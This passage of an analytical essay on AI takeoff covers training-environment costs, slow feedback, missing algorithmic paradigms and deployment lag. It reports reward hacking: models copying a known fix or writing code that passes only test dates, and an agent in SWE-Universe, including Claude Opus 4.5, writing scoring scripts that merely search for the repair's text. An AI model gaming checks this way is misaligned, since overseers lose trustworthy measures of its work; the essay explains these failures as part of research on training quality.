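Building a scorer that the model can't cheat is harder still. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks. In the calendar example, the model might find the programmer's repair in the project's later history and copy it, or write code that gives the right time only on the dates in the test. Such tricks are called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to them as the most important sign of quality. One founder said that achieving this resistance takes many rounds of checking.

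| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| Computing power for 64 attempts at one task | $480 |
| Computing power over a task's lifetime | $2,400 |

The last two figures come from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025). They assumed that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that a developer uses each task in five training runs. They argue that developers should spend more on tasks, because a bad $100 task can waste $2,400 of computing power. Their company, Mechanize, sells carefully made tasks, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. They expected the price of a task to reach a few thousand dollars soon, which is above the range that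 Barber and Denain's interviewees described.

### Who builds them, and how many developers need

More than 35 startups sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. Larger companies such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake recruit doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks and mark answers. AI developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

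Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from AI model developers, and paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, as 茄子 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Handshake's AI training business was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Both revenue figures cover all kinds of expert data, so spending on environments alone is lower. These sums are small next to Anthropic's compute bill, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion a quarter.

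A rough estimate of the cost of covering the whole economy can start from the 900 or so occupations that American statisticians distinguish. With 1,000 tasks per occupation, at $1,000 a task, the total would be $900 million, or about eight days of Anthropic's compute spending. But 1,000 tasks may be far too few, since DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks for coding alone when it trained its V3.2 model. With 25,000 tasks per occupation, the cost would be $22.5 billion, more than half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. If each of those tasks took an expert ten hours, the work would take about 110,000 people working full-time for a year.

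These are large sums, but the biggest developers could afford them over a few years. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding enough of them. For example, developers had to make sure that contractors weren't secretly using AI to write the tasks. A speaker at a conference run by AI Engineer (2026) reported that developers use 20 to 30 suppliers because they don't trust any one of them to expand without losing quality.

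The variety of training environments matters as well as the amount of data. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models with different numbers of environments, tasks and attempts. They measured failure by the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted a curve to the part that more data could remove. For agents that use apps and other tools, doubling the number of environments cut this part by about 27%, doubling the number of tasks by 17%, and doubling the attempts at each task by 9%. A developer with a thousand tasks in one copy of a spreadsheet program would therefore gain more from a new program than from more spreadsheet tasks.

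### Quick results and slow ones

A computer can check a calculation or run a program's tests in seconds. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in fields where answers can be checked this way. Chan and colleagues say AI research is also quick to check, because agents can test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress.

A presentation or a legal brief has no such test. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how data companies hire consultants and designers to write a scoring guide, or rubric, for slide decks. If experts had to mark every attempt themselves, a lawyer who charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes for each brief would cost $1,600 for 64 attempts. That is more than three times the cost of the computing power in Erdil and colleagues' example, and the developer would have to pay it again in every training run.

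Some results also take a long time to arrive. A manager may not know for six months whether a reorganisation has worked. The table compares this with a task that takes a minute to attempt and score.

| | Result after one minute | Result after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, one at a time | 525,600 | 2 |
| Attempts a year, 10,000 at a time | 5.3 billion | 20,000 |
| Chances a year to learn from the results before trying again | 525,600 | 2 |

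Developers can already run more than 10,000 coding environments at once. To run as many attempts at the six-month task, they would need 10,000 real organisations willing to let an unproven AI reorganise them. Even then, 20,000 attempts would be enough to try only about 300 tasks 64 times each. In a three-year takeoff, developers could train on the results only six times, and by the time each set of results arrived, they would probably have replaced the model that made the attempts.

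Intermediate checks can shorten the wait for feedback. He and colleagues found that scoring at least three steps within each attempt, instead of just the final result, helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. A developer could score a company's reorganisation after a week by how quickly staff answer customers. That would allow 52 rounds of learning a year, but the AI would learn to produce fast answers, whether or not the company was better off six months later.

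### Laboratories and robots

Feedback from a laboratory can come only as fast as the experiments run. Kourabi and Patel report that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. 64 attempts at $500 each would cost $32,000. Results also vary by chance, so a researcher needs nearly 400 trials of each method to reliably tell one that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time.

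Companies are building automated laboratories to produce more of this data. Periodic Labs plans to have AI test ideas in increasingly accurate simulations, then test the best ones physically. Medra aims to run biology experiments with hundreds of robots. More robots allow more experiments at once, and simulations can weed out bad ideas, but cells don't grow any faster. Kourabi and Patel also expect a steep learning curve, since engineers have been trying to automate laboratories for decades.

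Existing data can sometimes replace new experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 examples that biologists had already collected in a public database. But such collections are rare, and published results in many fields contradict each other.

Robots have similar limits. A robot practising picking up cups can't speed up time, and someone or something has to put the cups back after each attempt. At one attempt a minute, 1,000 robots working without a break would make 526 million attempts a year, so a large fleet could learn simple movements quickly. Learning to assemble a kitchen would take longer, because each attempt takes days and mistakes use up materials. Simulated robots can practise much faster, but what they learn may fail when real objects slip or bend differently from simulated ones.

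Robotics researchers also know less than software developers about what data they need. In November 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reported that nobody had systematically studied how the benefit of reinforcement learning in robotics grows with the variety of tasks. If variety matters as much in robotics as in software, robots will have to practise in many different homes and workplaces. The supply of data would then depend partly on how many robots manufacturers can build.

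### AI that builds environments

AI has already removed much of the shortage of training tasks in software. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 33 million proposed changes to public programs and kept about a million that looked suitable. An AI agent then installed each program and wrote a script to score repairs. This produced 807,693 working tasks from more than 52,000 projects, about 38 times as many tasks as in the earlier collection that Kourabi and Patel describe.

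The agent was supposed to write a script that failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one. Sometimes it cheated by writing a script that only searched the code for the words of the known repair, without running the program. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the same job, about one in twelve of its apparently successful scripts had this kind of flaw. Chen and colleagues had another AI look for such scripts and reject them. Some tasks still had unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions.

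AI can also create environments from scratch. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that produced 1,040 of them for $80, or about 8 cents each. Without checking, many such environments don't work. In one set of AI-made websites, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed, but automatic repairs raised this to 90.7%, according to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026). Tasks that AI writes in one pass are also often only superficially hard, with complicated wording around a problem that a similar model can already solve, according to *AutoGym* (2026). Longer tasks take more tokens to create. The 1,648 program-building tasks in *ProgramGym* (2026) took 137 billion tokens, or about 83 million each.

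The best evidence that invented environments teach useful skills comes from Apple. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) had an AI write 64 apps, such as shops and calendars, and 458,752 tasks to do in them. The AI also wrote a scorer and a sample solution for each task, and the system threw out tasks whose solution failed. Models trained on this material did better with apps they had never seen. Across three standard tests, they scored 30.5 percentage points higher than models trained on an earlier large collection. But they learned by imitating a stronger AI's successful attempts, because reinforcement learning would have been too expensive to repeat for the 849 models in the study. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether such environments can improve the strongest models further.

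He and colleagues tested how much artificial material developers can add before performance starts to collapse. In their tests, the limit was about 9.4 artificial environments for each real one, but only 3.4 artificial tasks for each real task. If those ratios held for the largest models, AI could multiply the supply of environments about tenfold before developers needed more real ones.

Training environments work best where there are good records of real work. Programmers publish millions of bug fixes together with tests, but there is no similar public record of company reorganisations with a reliable measure of their success. An AI can invent a company and a rule for scoring how well it is managed, but a model trained in that environment would learn only the first AI's existing assumptions about management.

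### AI judges, transfer and users

An AI judge with a rubric can mark essays or legal briefs in seconds. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, though some companies were trying to have AI write them.

A judge's occasional errors do the most harm on difficult tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the judge accepts every good attempt but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 good ones and 49 bad ones, so 71% of the attempts that training reinforces are bad. If the model succeeded half the time, the figure would be only 5%. AI judges are therefore more useful for improving a skill that a model already has than for teaching a new one. Training also pushes the model towards the kinds of bad attempts that the judge wrongly accepts.

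Developers might need fewer judges if practice on checkable tasks also improved other skills. Some transfer occurs. OpenAI's o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for that. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 researchers expected skill at coding to lead gradually to skill at AI research. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said practice in mathematics transfers less well to other abilities, and the head of Scale AI's environment products told Kantrowitz that transfer has "fundamental limitations".

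Most of the measured transfer is between tasks that a machine can check, as in Apple's tests. The evidence is less direct for work that people have to judge. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals in 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of human experts, and by January 2026 they rated GPT-5.2's work as good as the experts' or better 71% of the time. So AI can do well on tasks that a machine can't score. However, OpenAI was also buying expert data across many professions, so the result doesn't show how much of the skill came from mathematics and code. The tasks also take hours rather than months, and an expert can judge the finished document immediately.

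People who use AI products provide another source of feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its models partly on data from its users, such as whether programmers keep or delete a suggestion. Google could learn from hundreds of millions of people who use its documents and spreadsheets, though Kourabi and Patel think internal politics may slow it down. This data is plentiful and realistic, but it often records whether people liked an answer rather than whether it was right. It also comes mainly from fields that already use AI, so where organisations adopt AI slowly, developers get less data to improve it.

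### From a general shortage to a few slow fields

As AI takes over the building of environments for software and routine office work, developers can devote more of their money and management time to the remaining fields. Suppose ten fields each need the same amount of human effort, and AI takes over nine of them. If all the effort could move to the tenth, that field would get ten times as much. This would help a lot in law, which lacks good tasks and careful marking, although software engineers couldn't mark legal briefs. It would help much less in fields where developers wait six months for each result.

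The effect on takeoff depends on which fields remain slow to give feedback. AI research gives quick results, apart from its largest training runs, so a shortage of feedback in medicine or management wouldn't stop AI from improving its own software. But under Davidson's definition, takeoff ends only when AI can do all cognitive tasks, so a few slow fields could extend a capabilities takeoff long after AI had become able to do most work. They would also delay some of AI's largest benefits, such as new medicines.

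Slow feedback might matter less if AI could learn more from each result. A manager who sees the outcomes of two big projects a year has seen only 40 after two decades, yet many managers become good at the job. A model may attempt a single task 64 times in one round of training.

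## Whether progress has to wait for new kinds of algorithm

People can learn a job from far fewer examples than AI models need, and some researchers doubt that more training with current methods will ever close the gap. If a large share of cognitive work requires an ability that these methods can't produce at any affordable scale, progress towards full automation would stall until somebody found a new method. The length of that delay would be harder to predict than the time needed to build a chip fab.

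Much depends on whether existing kinds of algorithm could produce the missing abilities with more compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an ability that needs 1,000 times as much as today's largest training runs is three years away and requires no new idea. An ability that existing kinds of algorithm can't produce with any amount of compute requires a new kind, however many fabs open. Today's models fail at the task in both cases, so their failures alone don't show which case applies.

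The effect on takeoff also depends on which tasks need the ability. If AI can't do even 20% of cognitive work without it, takeoff starts later but doesn't necessarily last longer. If only the last tenth of the work needs it, takeoff starts no later but lasts longer.

### The abilities said to be missing

A new employee gets better at the job every week, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can carry lessons from one day to the next only as notes or text in its prompt. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* named continuous learning, memory, judgement and insight as possible gaps. It called them all debatable, since ChatGPT already had a form of memory, but added, "I dunno what's missing, but something is".

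People also learn from few examples. The same essay mentions that teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo's self-driving cars. This comparison overstates the teenagers' advantage, because they have already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Pretraining gives language models a similar head start, and since GPT-3 they have been able to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. But they lose what they learn this way once the prompt is gone. The data-saving training methods researchers have tried on text improve data efficiency by about a factor of five, which is small compared with 10,000.

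A third candidate is abstraction, the ability to take a principle from some cases and apply it to unfamiliar ones. The same 2023 review of Davidson's model that estimated the effect of an invasion of Taiwan also argued that language models lacked this ability. The reviewer thought that structural obstacles would keep models of the 2020 type from ever doing safety-critical work reliably, and that AI still needed one or two major breakthroughs to solve the problem.

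The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focuses on reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026). METR had just estimated that Anthropic's Mythos could complete software tasks that take a person 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. Marcus objected that "50% is a low bar" and that nobody had figures for 95% or 99%. He also thinks much of the recent improvement came from conventional software around the models, such as programs that run and check their code, rather than from larger models.

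Unreliability does the most damage in long projects. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He calls its abilities "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to the forecasts. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. It still grew, though, and part of the gap could be due to unclear instructions or messy records rather than a lack of ability.

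### What the record settles

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude is still a pretrained transformer with further training on top, yet it can form and use abstractions, at least in mathematics, so the reviewer was wrong to claim that language models can't handle abstraction.

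But mathematics is a favourable case, because Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so an AI can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. At a success rate of 50%, ten independent attempts include at least one success 99.9% of the time, and Lean identifies it. Nobody can check a legal strategy or a hospital's reorganisation like this, so Marcus's objection still applies to such work. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach, in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can manage a long project alone or keep learning on the job.

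The reviewer may still have been right that size alone wouldn't be enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), compares how well models predict text after pretraining with how capable they are after all their training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

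| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

After pretraining, o3 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4o, yet its final score is 22 points higher. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning that taught o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, scores only 10 points above GPT-4o.

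So AI did need a new method, but it came less than two years after the review, when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Whether o1 is a new paradigm depends partly on how the term is defined, because OpenAI built it on an ordinary pretrained transformer. If it is, new paradigms can arrive without a noticeable stall; otherwise, existing methods can go further than the reviewer expected.

### How often new methods arrive

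The transformer, training on human feedback, and reasoning through reinforcement learning are the usual examples of major new methods in language models. The table also includes mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces that idea to 1991.

| Method | First described | In leading language models | Wait |
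|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Early 2020s | About 30 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 | 1 year |
| Training on human feedback | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| Reasoning through reinforcement learning | About 2022 | 2024 | About 2 years |

The long waits suggest that the next important method may already exist in a neglected paper. Researchers would then have to recognise it and make it work at scale, which might be quicker than inventing it.

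Leaving out mixture of experts, major methods reached leading models in 2018, 2022 and 2024, or about every three years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of waiting more than t years for the next one is

e^(−t/3)

This gives a 37% chance of no new method during a three-year takeoff and a 4% chance of none in ten years. But a new method may not supply the missing ability. If only one in three does, the average wait for one that does is nine years, and the chances of not getting one rise to 72% and 33%. Three examples are a very small sample, and people choose them in hindsight because they worked.

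A rough calculation shows how the risk of needing a new method affects forecasts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that takeoff needs one more method, and that the wait for it would average nine years. The most likely delay and the median delay are both zero, but the average delay is 2.7 years, and there is a one in ten chance that the delay exceeds 9.9 years.

Once a method works, other companies copy it quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's o1, and Anthropic followed a month later. The full benefit can take longer to appear. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

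Nostalgebraist suspects that the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI's help with research, is the delayed effect of reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that a big research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This isn't decisive, because OpenAI's faster progress also lasted after it introduced reasoning, though METR did see internal evidence that outsiders can't check. If he is right, a further acceleration may have to wait for another new method.

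The benefits of reasoning have also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress stayed on its old trend on the fourth, which uses unusual programming tasks and allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

### Whether breakthroughs depend on scale

By one estimate, better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

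One large exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times as much to reach a better level, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's training runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gap grew to roughly 350 times at the scale of 2023's. The other exception was the Chinchilla rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it is trained on. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct.

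If this is right, algorithmic progress has depended on a few big ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew. Progress would slow if no other idea of that kind were found, or if compute grew much more slowly. This supports the missing-paradigm argument better than any list of tasks that AI still fails at.

But Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters, so their results for large models are long extrapolations. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that they tested only six changes and left out many that DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi K2 use. Small improvements can also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, 82 improvements since May 2024, with an average speedup of only about 4.4% each, have cut the training time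 about 33-fold. Some of them only make better use of the chips or suit one small model, but developers have since used Muon, a training technique from the contest, in models as large as Kimi K2.

Discovering a method may take far less compute than getting the full benefit from it. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the original base transformer was trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about 150 million times less than Grok 4. The transformer still matched or beat a translation system trained with more than 20 times as much compute. But the scale-dependent methods that Sanderson and colleagues tested made their smallest models worse, so a researcher who tried such a method only at that size would have rejected it.

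Comparing models of several sizes can prevent this mistake. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with size even among models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Researchers with little compute could therefore spot some promising methods by how quickly they improve with size, although other methods may show their advantage only in much larger models.

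Scale also matters for the software feedback loop, because training runs would stop growing if the supply of chips did. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) agrees that this should lower estimates of the loop's strength, but argues that the correction is small. In a hypothetical example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms appear to become 3.3 times as efficient, but would have become only 2.5 times as efficient without the extra compute. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows much less in that time than in a year. A new method would also start at the scale of today's largest training runs, so it could be very valuable straight away.

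### The pretraining acceleration of 2026

Pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits in late 2024. That December, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported that pretraining progress had sped up sharply.

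The record uses log-perplexity, another name for the loss. For each token in a test text, here OpenAI's own code, it takes

−ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

and averages the results. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40%. A model that began producing major results in mathematics in 2026 scored about 0.76, or 47%.

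*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was mostly catching up. It had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of ordinary research and use its accumulated chips all at once. If so, the long-run average would be a better guide to the future than the recent rate. From GPT-4 to the model that scored 0.76, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, which is about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one.

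The measurement has problems too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and a comparison that doesn't correct for this would make early progress look too slow. But Microsoft also has better pretraining. Its MAI-2 scored 0.819 on the same test, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

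The catch-up explanation also weakens the case that progress needs a new paradigm. For two years, outsiders could have taken OpenAI's lack of progress in pretraining as a sign that the method had reached its limit, when the company may have had trouble making it work at a larger scale. Other apparent limits may also turn out to be problems of execution.

Pachocki expects more surprising abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, or in 16 months at 0.045 a year. Continuous learning may not be among the new abilities, since a better model of fixed text still stops learning when its training ends.

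If pretraining stalled again, other improvements could continue. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), compared models whose parameters are public. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores still rose about half as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%) as those of the best public models. It isn't clear whether this holds for the leading companies' models, or whether it would continue for long without better pretraining.

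### If AI finds the next method

AI systems that do research might shorten the wait for a new paradigm. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027. His main evidence is the sudden run of results in mathematics after OpenAI upgraded to the model that scored 0.76. He also says that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, so a shortage of chips could slow the AI systems' work in this field.

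Evidence from earlier in 2026 is less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the March record in the NanoGPT speedrun. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training only about 1.5% and 1% faster. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original. Stronger models have come out since, and OpenAI says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent ones. But those contributions may be refinements of existing designs rather than the invention of a successor to the transformer.

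If AI made the search twice as fast, an average wait of nine years would fall to four and a half. AI could shorten the search further by checking old papers for neglected ideas, which people have little time to do.

Progress could also jump when the pause ends. Chipmakers would keep producing chips during the pause unless investors lost confidence. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 16 times as much AI computing power after three years, and the new method could use it immediately. If the method's advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's did, the jump would be larger. A missing paradigm could therefore delay the end of takeoff by years but make its last part very fast, leaving little time to react.

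### What forecasters expect

People outside the AI companies tend to expect a longer wait. In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading developers. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

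This milestone is harder than AGI in Davidson's sense, which only has to match a human professional. Even so, it would take two or three missing methods, found one after another with an average wait of nine years each, to explain a date around 2050. The forecasters may also have had other delays in mind, such as slow feedback in medicine and management.

They answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and before METR's report on Anthropic, which surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 1.9 times.

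## How long organisations take to put AI to work

The deployment lag is the time organisations take to start using AI for a job once AI can do it. Davidson's takeoff model leaves out this lag, except for the year that its term "readily" allows for adjustments. That year assumes organisations make the adjustments a priority, and most have other priorities.

### From a capable model to changed work

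Even if current models read suppliers' invoices well enough for a wholesaler to use them, somebody at the company first has to notice the opportunity. In a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey covered in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 41% of workers at small businesses said it was unclear how AI applied to their business. Firms that have a plan tend to act on it within months. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June use had risen in line with those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Better AI should help companies notice opportunities sooner, because an agent that can look through a company's work can also suggest what to automate.

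The wholesaler then has to connect the AI to its data and tools. Its prices may be in one system, its delivery notes on paper and its agreed discounts in a manager's email. Tim Walsh, head of the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, says in Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) that many companies have decades-old processes and have to clean up their data before they can build AI into those processes. AI can do much of this work itself, since it is good at writing software to connect systems and at matching inconsistent records. But a person still has to decide whether an AI may see salaries or make payments. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 47% of workers named privacy or security as an obstacle.

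How long testing takes depends on how rare the errors are and how much each one costs. To be 95% confident that an AI makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 invoices, a company needs to see it process about 3,000 in a row without one. At 50 a day, that takes 60 working days. The company could run the test on old invoices in an afternoon, but those don't show what happens when a supplier changes its format or tries to cheat the new system. Better AI can shorten tests that use records, but not tests in which the company has to wait for the consequences.

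The next step is redesigning the work. If AI processes an invoice in a minute but a manager approves payments only on Fridays, suppliers are paid no sooner. Only 20% of departments have fully transformed their workflows using AI, according to an October 2026 survey by the Wharton School and GBK Collective, reported in Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem*. AI can draft a new workflow in minutes, but staff have to learn it and managers have to agree on who loses authority.

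Someone also has to be responsible for AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its website's chatbot had given wrong information about refunds. An airline can afford that, but a hospital or a bank usually needs a regulator's approval, an insurer's agreement or both before using AI. These depend on evidence from real use and on how quickly courts and legislatures act. AI can prepare the paperwork faster, but it would probably help more by making fewer mistakes.

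Finally, AI use has to spread from the first firms to everyone else. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster as firms copy each other, then slowly again among the last holdouts. In the standard formula for this S-shaped curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor in each period. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms were using AI in some business function around the end of 2025, and that 22% expected to be using it within six months. If the ratio kept growing at the rate these figures imply, 80% of firms would use AI by late 2031. Better AI could speed this up by making adoption more profitable. Software companies could also speed it up by adding AI to products that firms already use. The wholesaler, for example, might get its invoice AI in an update to its accounting program.

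### Why reliability delays unsupervised use

Most organisations now have a person check what AI produces. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far AI is from making this unnecessary. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in four attempts was enough, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants.

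For the wholesaler, the error rate determines whether checking is worth the trouble. Suppose that a person takes 10 minutes to process an invoice, or 3 minutes to check the AI's work, and that checking catches every mistake. If the AI gets 3% of invoices wrong and a person redoes those, each invoice takes 3.3 minutes on average. The work goes three times as fast, and a faster AI wouldn't improve on that. Without checking, it takes no staff time at all until a mistake causes trouble. Leaving out the check saves time if an undetected mistake costs less than

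checking time / error rate + time to redo the work

This comes to 110 minutes with a 3% error rate and about 50 hours with a 0.1% error rate. So when errors become rarer, a company can sensibly stop checking many more kinds of work, even though the AI looks hardly any better at a single task. Work in which a mistake can kill someone may need checking at either rate.

The exam exaggerates the problem for ordinary office work. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model had got it wrong, and 73% of the remaining errors involved vision rather than text. People also make mistakes, but organisations know from long experience which ones to expect. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in six months, so better AI is probably shortening this step quickly. Organisations still have to test again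 to find out that a new model is more reliable.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The best-known example of a long deployment lag is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), partly to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity didn't accelerate sharply until the 1920s.

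A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and factories had several storeys to keep the shafts short. At first, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with electric motors that drove the old shafts. This saved some fuel but left the factory's layout unchanged. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

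Much of the delay in electrifying factories was reasonable. Owners had working steam-powered factories and would have lost money by scrapping them early, electricity was expensive until utilities grew, and few engineers or architects knew how to design the new kind of plant. Manufacturing productivity accelerated in the 1920s, roughly 40 years after the first power stations, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the growth of electric motors.

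Reorganisation of this kind can make productivity appear to fall. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 people make 100 units of output a year. One year, ten of them redesign the work instead. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output because nobody has sold it. The next year all 100 people return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, partly because the statistics now count the benefits of the redesign but didn't count the redesign itself.

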